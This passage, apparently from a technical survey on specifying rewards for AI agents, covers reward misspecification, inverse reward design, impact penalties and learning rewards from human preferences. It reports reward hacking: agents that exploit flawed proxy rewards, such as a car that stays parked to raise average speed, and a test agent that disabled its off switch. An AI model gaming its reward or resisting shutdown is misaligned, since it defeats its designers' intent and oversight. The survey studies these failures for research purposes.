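Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects more generally to inferring an agent's goal from its reward function. In 2022 he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it during training, and is not what the trained agent tries to obtain. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. This process does not require the robot to have a concept of reward, let alone to prefer reward to a tidy room. On this view, designers should judge a reward function by the habits it will build in the agent.

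CoinRun fits the argument well, since the agent seems to pursue neither reward nor the coin. People also fit it to some extent. *Reward Function Design*, a 2025 post on brain-like AI, gives the example of someone who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person has learned to judge that taking it would be bad, and acts on that judgement.

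The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts Turner's argument with the view of the writer Gwern, who maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, such as the one that trained the CoinRun agent. An agent that plans by predicting the reward of each option and choosing the one with the highest prediction does aim at reward fairly literally. But its predictions usually come from a learned estimate, and *Reward Function Design* warns that this estimate can differ from the true reward function in unfamiliar situations.

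Another reply cites a mathematical result that most reinforcement learning algorithms produce an agent that maximises the reward, given unlimited time in a finite environment that the agent explores fully. In the discussion below *Reward Function Design*, its author accepts this result but writes that outside those conditions "all bets are off", and that a trained agent may or may not even be aware of the reward function. Real training never meets the conditions, so the theorem does not show that a trained agent will maximise its reward.

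Turner has since accepted that language models weaken one part of his case. The rubbish robot does no reasoning about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen a tendency to reason about what would score well.

None of this makes a faulty reward safer. Training strengthened whatever raised the boat's score, so the boat ended up circling in the lagoon whether or not it cared about the score. But Turner's objection does undermine the hope that a correct reward is enough. Checking returns on paper shows which behaviour training will favour among the situations it covers, and CoinRun shows that an agent can do everything right in those situations for the wrong reason.

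### Flaws that only stronger agents find

A reward can also pass every test because the agents used in testing are too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early systematic evidence of this. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of increasing ability on each, mainly by making the neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger. They measured the results with a separate reward that they treated as the true one.

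| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall in stronger agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic policy | Too little weight on health | No |
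| Pandemic policy | No political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Video game | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes, gradually |

The third row shows how an abrupt failure can happen. The agent controlled some of the cars in a simulation where traffic from a side road joins a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop at the end of the side road and stay there. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car in would slow all 21 cars to 27 metres per second. If that car stays stopped, the average speed of the 21 cars is 20 × 30/21, or 28.6 metres per second. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the car never joins, even though its passengers never reach their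 destination.

Four of the nine flaws did no harm as networks grew, so an imperfect reward doesn't always produce a worse agent when the agent improves. Longer training can also make an agent stronger. When the video game's reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks caused no problem, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across the trajectories that Pan and colleagues sampled, even when the agent went on to exploit the difference between them. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also measures agreement over a sample, so it could miss such a flaw too. If all the trajectories come from weak agents that merge normally, average speed may rank them much as commuters would. Adding the parked car to the sample would expose the flaw, which is a good reason to include inaction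 in the comparison, as Knox and colleagues do.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problematic agents without access to the true reward. They measured how far a new agent's choices departed from those of a smaller agent whose behaviour people had approved. One detector distinguished acceptable agents from problematic ones well in some tasks, but every detector they report performed close to chance in at least one. These were small networks trained from scratch on simulated tasks, so we can't use the experiments to predict at what size a modern language model would start to exploit a given flaw. They do show that the absence of problems in weaker agents is poor evidence that a stronger one will behave acceptably.

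Stopping training early would limit how thoroughly an agent exploits a faulty reward. But *Reward Function Design* cautions that the less closely training fits the agent to the reward, the more the agent's goals depend on accidents of what it learned first and how it extends that to new situations. A designer who relies less on the reward therefore has to choose the training situations more carefully.

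## Inferring the preferences a designer did not write down

The situations in which a designer tests a reward are evidence of what the designer meant. A missing penalty for lava is good evidence that the designer doesn't mind lava if the reward was tested beside a volcano, but almost none if it was tested on a lawn. Several methods use such evidence by having the agent treat the written reward as a clue to the intended objective and look for more clues in the state of a room or in how skilled people work.

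### A written reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward function and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and if it follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

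A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same driving on Alice's maps. Her choice of one reward over the other therefore gives the robot no information about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a general assumption: the better a proxy reward makes the agent behave in the training environment, judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write it. As a formula,

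$$P(\hat r\mid r^*,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,V(\hat r;r^*)\big)}{\sum_{r'}\exp\big(\beta\,V(r';r^*)\big)}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy, $r^*$ the true reward and $\tilde M$ the training environment. $V(\hat r;r^*)$ is the expected true return of an agent that follows $\hat r$ in that environment, and the sum runs over every proxy the designer could have written. The number $\beta$ stands for the designer's skill. At 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and at high values the designer nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward once the robot has seen the proxy:

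$$P(r^*\mid\hat r,\tilde M)\;\propto\;P(\hat r\mid r^*,\tilde M)\,P(r^*).$$

The last factor is the prior, which is how likely the robot considered each true reward beforehand.

Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target. The direct route takes 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, and the detour takes 6 steps on dirt. Every step subtracts 1 from the reward. Alice can write a reward that subtracts another 3 for each step on grass, or one that ignores grass. She writes the one that penalizes grass, and the robot takes the detour. At the start, the robot considers four possible true rewards equally likely: a step on grass subtracts either another 3 or nothing more, and a step on lava is worth either −20 or +20. The calculation below uses $\beta=1$.

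- If Alice minds the grass, the detour is worth −6 to her and the direct route −10. The chance that she writes the grass penalty is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-10})$, or 0.98.
- If she does not mind, the two routes are worth −6 and −4, and the chance is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4})$, or 0.12.
- The value of lava changes neither figure, because neither route crosses any.

The probability that Alice minds the grass rises from 0.5 to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or 0.89. The two values for lava remain equally likely.

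Now the robot reaches a new map. A direct route of 4 steps crosses one square of lava, and a detour of 6 steps avoids it.

| How the robot judges a route | Across the lava | Around the lava |
|---|---|---|
| By the written reward | −4 | −6 |
| By the average over possible true rewards | −4 | −6 |
| By the worst of the possible true rewards | −24 | −6 |

Averaging doesn't help, because −20 and +20 cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route whose worst case is least bad, which takes it around the lava. For the same reason, the robot would avoid an unfamiliar square that held a pot of gold. They accept this limitation and expect that robots will eventually use the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. One question about lava would be enough, so Alice would not need to think of lava in advance.

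In simulations on random maps, robots that reasoned this way entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward. The method also handled a small model of the boat race, in which points and progress had risen together until the agent found the lagoon. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the new map some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward should have used, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

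In a harder test, the robot got no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Every method did worse when her reward relied on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was quite likely to label some of the lava as target.

No human designer took part in these experiments. In the simpler ones, the researchers drew the proxy reward at random, so the results test the inference but not the assumption about how people choose rewards. The method still seems well suited to designers like those Booth and colleagues studied, whose rewards often worked only in easy layouts, but the robot would have to know which layouts the designer looked at.

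### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually adjust a single reward until it works in all their test environments, and a change that corrects the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different reward for each environment instead. The robot treats each one as a separate clue and multiplies the likelihoods:

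$$P(r^*\mid\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_N)\;\propto\;P(r^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\hat r_i\mid r^*,\tilde M_i).$$

Only a candidate for the true reward that explains all $N$ choices keeps a high probability. The robot then plans with the average of the remaining candidates, not the worst case.

Ratner and colleagues ran two studies comparing separate rewards for each environment with a single reward for all of them. In one, 30 people used sliders to set the value of different terrains on five grid maps. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods. On average, separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time, and participants rated them 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. Regret, the true return that a robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour, was 69.8 percent lower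 in new environments.

The result is encouraging because the researchers had not selected the participants, who were online workers, for any knowledge of robotics. But the researchers showed them the path the robot was supposed to take, so the participants only had to turn that path into numbers and never had to work out what they wanted. The method therefore helps with the part of the job that calls for reinforcement learning expertise. It may not help a designer who forgets about dirty furniture, since they would presumably forget it in all five rooms.

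In follow-up experiments with five kinds of terrain in total, separate rewards worked better when each map contained three or four of them. The two methods did about equally well when each map contained all five, because the designer had to weigh everything at once anyway, and when each map contained only two, because either job was easy. The saving in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

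A robot learns least about the true reward from the test environments that are easiest for the designer. People took longer to design rewards for maps on which few rewards produced the right path, but those maps led to lower regret afterwards, because a reward that works on such a map is more likely to be close to the true one.

### What an intact vase suggests

A room can contain evidence about preferences that its owner never thought to mention. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that if Alice did not care about the vase in the middle of her floor, she would probably have broken it by now. If an indifferent Alice has an even chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room, the chance that it is still whole after ten crossings is 1 in 1,024. If she takes care, it is almost certain to be whole. An intact vase is therefore about a thousand times more likely if she takes care than if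 she is indifferent. Dust on the vase is not evidence about whether she wants it there, because it would settle either way.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* develops this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past:

1. Assume that Alice acted in the room for $T$ steps before the robot arrived, and that she usually, though not always, chose actions with a high return by her own reward.
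2. Guess her reward $\theta$, a set of weights on listed features of the room, such as the number of broken vases.
3. Add up the probabilities, under that guess, of all the ways she could have spent those steps and left the room in its present state $s_0$. This sum is $p(s_0\mid\theta)$.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the sum, and repeat until it stops rising.
5. Add the result to the reward that Alice specified for the robot: $\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$.

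The number $\lambda$ sets how much the specified task counts, which matters because the specified and inferred rewards often conflict. The inferred reward mostly favours leaving things as they are, while a task usually requires changing something. If Alice's room is a mess, the robot will not infer that she likes tidiness, even though she has just told it to tidy up. Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer a robot that noticed the conflict and asked her. They added the two rewards together as a simple way to demonstrate the algorithm.

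The method fails when the vase stands far from Alice's usual path. If she had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of bumping into it on each crossing, it would survive ten crossings 99 percent of the time even if she didn't care about it. Its survival is therefore almost no evidence that she cares. In the researchers' test, the vase was far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's, and the robot broke it.

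The robot spared the vase when the researchers stopped telling it where Alice had started. One possible starting point was the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase. The paper presents this as a case in which uncertainty improves the result, but the improvement seems fortunate, because the robot credited Alice with taking care to avoid the vase when she may never have needed to.

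The assumed length of Alice's past, $T$, also affects what the robot infers. If $T$ is too small, almost any reward could explain the room. If it is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid but misjudges what to do. Two apples in a basket suggest that Alice wants apples if she has had only a short time to collect them, but that she hardly cares if she has had 100 steps. Some preferences leave no evidence. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. This matters little for a household robot but could matter more for a system with wider powers.

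### Penalising every change

An impact penalty protects the vase without any theory of Alice. At each step, the designer subtracts from the reward a measure $d$ of how far the state $s$ has moved from some baseline state $b$:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-k\,d(s_{t+1};b_{t+1}).$$

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that could break a vase to save a few steps with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The weight $k$ on the side-effect penalty should be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the few steps saved, but not the reward for the omelette.

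The choice of baseline can create odd incentives of its own:

- **The starting state.** A robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because eating it would be an irreversible change.
- **What would have happened if the robot had never acted.** A robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back, since the vase would have broken without it.
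- **What would happen if the robot did nothing at this step.** This removes both incentives, but the robot has to predict delayed effects, such as the fate of a vase that it has just put on the belt.

The measure $d$ needs care too. If the penalty depends only on whether the robot could restore the baseline, breaking one vase incurs the full penalty and the next 99 are free. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of access over all states:

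$$d(s;b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(b;x)-R(s;x),\,0\big),$$

where $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $s$ to $x$, and $|S|$ is the number of states. Each broken vase now puts more states out of reach.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their penalty compares how well the robot could pursue each of several auxiliary rewards after taking action $a$ and after doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

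$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return still available under auxiliary reward $i$. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a robot that stops people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in their small grid worlds. They take this as evidence that damage to one goal tends to damage many others.

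The basic version of their method looked only one step ahead and still disabled its off switch in one test. When the penalty's weight was above 1, the agent never completed its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) revisits this penalty, and the designer still supplies the auxiliary rewards.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* compares inference with two penalties, one for any change in the listed features and the other using the reachability measure above.

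| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty for changed features | Reachability penalty | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that the robot must not break | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples that Alice wants harvested but did not mention | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, as the reward specifies | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
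| Train that needs a battery, which the reward omits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the robot with the simplest penalty immediately broke the train to stop it from changing position. The inventors of the inference method built these tests to display its properties, so the number of successes in each column means little. The last two rows are more informative. A penalty protects things that nobody has needed to protect, but it also discourages changes that people want. In the restaurant, a penalty would keep the wine cabinet upright even if no waiter had ever gone near it, but it would also penalize the robot for uncorking a bottle.

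### Common sense shared between tasks

Much of what a designer leaves out is the same from one task to the next. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split the reward for task $t$ into two parts:

$$r_t=\bar r_t+r_{\text{CS}}.$$

The designer writes the first part of the reward, which covers the task, such as getting the rubbish into the bin. The second part is a common-sense reward that applies to every task. For example, a household robot should always handle delicate objects gently, save electricity and close cupboard doors. Glazer and colleagues try to learn this part from expert demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from behaviour.

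Their version trains an agent together with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's. The agent receives more reward when the discriminator classifies its steps as the expert's. So that they could check the result, the researchers invented two simple common-sense rules for a simulated robot arm. The arm should move its hand at a set speed and keep the overall size of its commands near a set value.

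The first experiment used a single task and 60,000 trajectories from one expert. The agent that trained alongside the discriminator learned the right speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task with the same target. The learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true rule. The discriminator had been trained only to distinguish the expert from the current agent, so there was no guarantee that its output would guide an untrained one.

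Next they varied the target within a task and then the task itself. The table shows how close new agents came to the set value, where 100 percent is perfect.

| Source of the common-sense reward | Speed | Size of commands |
|---|---|---|
| One task, tested on new targets in that task | 82–93% | 90–92% |
| One task, tested on other tasks | 20–50% | 43–63% |
| Six tasks, tested on an unseen task | 86% | 92% |
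| None, on the same unseen task | 40% | 52% |

A common-sense reward learned from one task seems to have been about as useful on other tasks as no common-sense reward at all, although the second and fourth rows cover different tasks. This is striking because the rule about commands does not depend on the state of the world. With six tasks, the correlation between learned and true rewards on an unseen task rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for commands. The cause of the poor transfer from one task resembles that of the CoinRun failure. Many accidental features distinguish an expert from a beginner within a single task, and using varied tasks removes most of them.

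Splitting the reward also helped agents complete the unseen task. They succeeded about 99 percent of the time with the split, but only 64 to 68 percent of the time with one combined reward learned for each task, even though the combined method had demonstrations of the unseen task.

These rules were inferred under conditions very different from the restaurant's. The experts were agents trained on the true rule, and each supplied about 10,000 trajectories, far more than any waiter could. The split also assumes that common sense adds the same amount in every task, but a good waiter carries soup more slowly than an empty tray.

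### Choosing what to watch

Varying the environment can also help, because demonstrations in a single environment cannot distinguish between rewards that lead to the same best behaviour there. For example, two rewards may differ only by a potential-based bonus, which cancels around every loop and so leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If the learned reward attaches this bonus to an action such as "go left", the bonus cancels only while going left leads to the same place as it did in the demonstrations. After someone moves a wall, the bonus may change the agent's behaviour.

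Earlier research showed that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can resolve this ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to choose when the expert has little time but the environment is easy to change, as in a driving simulator. Their method first shows the expert each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

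In experiments, the method learned a reward that transferred as well as those from other methods, with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations. On a set of 100 small mazes, a version without the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as simple rotation did after 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off every goal but left open floor, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another.

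Villin and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations reduce only part of the error in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. For example, a robot could watch waiters work any number of ordinary evenings and still not learn what a waiter should do in a power cut.

### Preferences and mistakes

All these methods assume that people mostly act in line with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why every method needs some such assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. An observer sees only $\pi$. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward remains possible, because some planner would turn it into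 that behaviour.

Suppose Alice always walks around the vase. Each row of this table explains everything she does.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep the vase whole, among other sensible things | Fairly well, with human weaknesses |
| The exact opposite of all this | As badly as she chooses well in the first row |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To make precisely the moves she makes | By taking the best next move |

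Watching her in more rooms won't distinguish between these explanations, because they predict the same behavior in every room. This makes the problem worse than the one Villin and colleagues address.

Scientists commonly prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The second row is about as simple as the first because its program adds only two minus signs, one on the reward and one inside the planner. The last two rows need little more than a description of what Alice does. Any explanation must be able to generate that description, so these two are close to the shortest possible.

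The sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. This requires a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but they do not prove it. Their proofs about the other rows assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which the operations they use are short.

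"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that an observer who wants to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

The result does little to weaken the inference about the vase, because we can rule out the second row by assuming only that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite. Cases in which people make the same mistake every time are harder, because the methods above treat errors as random slips that average out. If someone on a diet eats cake every evening, a robot using these methods will conclude that the person wants cake and doesn't want to diet. Asking the person may help in practice, but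 the theorem still applies, because the answer is another piece of behaviour that the robot has to interpret.

### People who are not trying to teach

A robot can also misread people by assuming that they are trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone cross a garden to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who doesn't mind the grass and only wants to get across may take either the lawn or the pavement, but someone who wants to teach the robot that grass is fine will deliberately walk on it. A robot that expects teaching therefore treats a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that grass is off limits, which is too strong a conclusion if the person was only crossing the garden.

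Milli and Dragan call the two kinds of people literal and pedagogic. Let $H_0$ be a literal person and $R_0$ the robot that responds best to one, and let $H_1$ be a pedagogic person and $R_1$ the robot that responds best to one. Person and robot share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. If $U_{ij}$ is the payoff when person $H_i$ works with robot $R_j$, then

$$U_{01}\le U_{00}\le U_{10}\le U_{11}.$$

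The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best partner for the person it expects. The middle step holds because teaching means adapting to the literal robot so that the result is at least as good as acting literally. So a robot that expects teaching from a literal person can never do better than a robot that expects literal behavior from a person who is teaching.

They checked this against demonstrations from 60 people who moved through grids with three colours of tile, each of which was either safe or carried a penalty. One group knew that a learner would see their demonstrations. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were not teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model was a better description than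 the literal model for only 70 percent of those people. In simulations with that mixture, the robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, which explains only part of the result.

A model that predicts people's actions more accurately may still infer their goals less accurately. Milli and Dragan construct an example in which a person has one of two goals, and one action fits both. The robot's prior treats the goals as equally common, but goal two is twice as common in the data. The first model gives the correct frequency of the shared action for each goal, while the second overstates it for goal two. The second model guesses the person's goal better because its error offsets the error in the prior.

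Inverse reward design treats the choice of a reward as something like teaching, since it assumes that Alice chose her reward based on how the robot would behave. In the Hungry Thirsty study, participant 25 seems instead to have written down how pleasant each state was. If the robot assumed that the participant had chosen that reward deliberately for a layout with food far from water, it would conclude that the participant probably wanted an agent that never eats.

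### What the designer still has to supply

In most of these methods, the reward is a weighted sum of features that someone listed beforehand. For example, the robot that simulated Alice's past had a hand-written feature for broken vases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if they had described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would have come close to the true reward. A robot can infer the weight of something the designer forgot to value, but only if its features distinguish that thing from others. A domain expert is best placed to say which distinctions matter.

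Modelling the person requires a different kind of knowledge. Somebody has to decide how skilled the designer is, how long Alice has lived in the room or how noisily an expert acts, and a head waiter would not know what value to give $\beta$. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that Bayesian methods need a prior chosen to suit the expected properties of the true reward, so the designer still has to supply some expectations about the objective, as a probability distribution.

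Cautious planning also requires choosing a reference point. The worst case for a route depends on what the robot compares it with, because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got substantially different results. The average behaviour in the training environment worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

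Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to make listing features manageable for people without such training. Their process starts with a task described in ordinary language and guides the user from broad objectives to outcomes that a computer can measure. An algorithm then uses the causal relations among these outcomes to select a smaller set that represents the rest. Finally, the user chooses the better of two options in a series of questions, and these choices determine the weights. The first step still depends on what the user can think of. If nobody mentions dirt on the furniture at that step, and no listed outcome happens to capture it, none of the later questions will be about dirt.

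## Learning the reward from human judgments and expert rubrics

People recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can list it in advance, so a designer can collect their judgments of what an agent does and have a program fit a reward to them. Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued for this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception they mention, because judging a bare answer can take as much work as finding it, though an explanation alongside the answer helps.

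With this approach, people also don't have to do the arithmetic that many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study got wrong. They only judge behaviour, and the learning algorithm assigns credit to the individual steps.

### From choices to numbers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work with neural networks and a modest amount of human time. Their agent learns from a predicted reward while people watch pairs of short clips of its behaviour and pick the better one of each pair. A second network, the reward model, keeps adjusting its predictions $\hat r$ to fit those choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players:

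$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the predicted chance that the judge prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$, and each sum adds up the predicted rewards for the observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ in one clip. Training lowers the following loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum\Big(\mu_1\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu_2\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big)$$

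If the judge picks the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose that in one clip the robot waiter hurries past the wine cabinet and scrapes it, and in the other it walks around the cabinet. The reward model at first scores the hurried clip higher, but the judge picks the careful one.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Total predicted reward, careful clip | 1 | 2 |
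| Total predicted reward, hurried clip | 2 | 1 |
| Predicted chance that the judge picks the careful clip | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Loss | 1.31 | 0.31 |

A real update changes the totals much less than this, and thousands of other comparisons also affect them. The model can only learn that scraping furniture is bad from what the rejected clips have in common.

If the clips are equally long, adding the same number to the reward for every step changes none of these predictions, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies. Knox warns that adding a constant can change the best policy when runs differ in length. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem when they removed variable-length runs. They did so because ending a run when the robot falls over hints to the agent that falling is bad, and they wanted all such guidance to come from people.

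### Nine hundred choices and a backflip

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. Training it took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for this by hand, but people can recognize a backflip.

Nobody had to write a reward for the backflip, but the researchers did the judging themselves, so it is weak evidence that untrained people can teach an agent. Better evidence comes from more ordinary tasks, such as simulated walking and Atari games, for which contractors did most of the judging. They were given a description of one or two sentences and took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for agents to perform nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. Depending on the task,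 human choices ranged from half as efficient as a program's error-free choices to equally efficient, and on one task they were better.

Although the contractors needed no reinforcement learning expertise, running the project took a good deal of it. The researchers trained several reward models at once, tuned them to prevent overfitting, and allowed for a 10 percent chance that a judge answers at random. They also had to keep collecting judgments throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. The reward model had apparently learned only part of the game from the early clips.

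### What a judge expects to happen next

In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that starts with random moves rarely passes another car. The human judges tended to favour clips in which the agent made any progress toward passing a car, and an agent trained on their choices played better than one trained on the game's own score with a standard algorithm. The judges were shaping the reward without knowing it, because they chose clips based on what they thought would come next.

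Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, examine how this affects the learned reward. The Bradley–Terry model above adds up only the reward inside each clip, as if judges ignored the future. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the treasure is five steps to the right and worth 10, and each step costs 1. Clip A shows one step to the left, toward the edge, and clip B shows two steps to the right.

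| What the judge takes into account | Clip A | Clip B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what happens in the clip | −1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Also the future, believing that left is a dead end | 3 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Also the future, believing that the left edge leads round to the treasure | 8 | 5 | 0.95 |

In the second row, clip A leaves the robot six steps from the treasure, so the future is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the clip's total is 3. In the third row, clip A leaves it one step away, so the total is 8. The two judges choose opposite clips even though they want the same thing.

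An agent can interpret such choices in three ways, which differ in the score that they assume the judge compares:

| Score | Formula | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | Leaves no room for beliefs, so they end up in the reward |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t \big(Q_*(s_t,a_t)-V_*(s_t)\big)$ | Assumes that the judge's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ | Needs a second function, $V$, for what the judge expects |

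The second score measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Suppose the judge prefers clip A because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around. An agent that knows the grid has a dead end, and assumes that the judge knows it too, will conclude that something very valuable is at the left edge. With the third score, the mistake goes into $V$, the judge's estimate of future reward from the clip's last state, so the agent can discard $V$ and keep $r$.

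Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. Some reward function must express what the judge wants over the long run, and the judge must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, every such method needs normative assumptions, and the second condition is one of them. It must hold for every possible pair of clips, which seems optimistic when contractors get tired after hundreds of comparisons in a day.

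In their chess example, a judge who only wants to win will usually choose clips in which the opponent's queen is captured. A strong player would make an exception when the queen is bait. A beginner would miss this, and if the agent learns from partial returns, that mistake becomes part of its goal. So judging requires less knowledge than writing a reward, but it still requires knowledge of the domain.

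### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers of language models have used the same method on pairs of written answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises a known weakness of this method. Past a certain point, further training against a learned reward model lowers the score a more reliable model gives. It is also hard to tell which qualities such a reward model has learned to reward. Researchers have therefore turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to one particular question. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and similar collections cover law, finance and consulting.

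Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that turns a rubric into a reward. A language model acts as the grader and decides for each criterion $k$ whether it holds ($g_k=1$) or not ($g_k=0$). Desirable properties have a positive weight $w_k$ and undesirable ones a negative weight:

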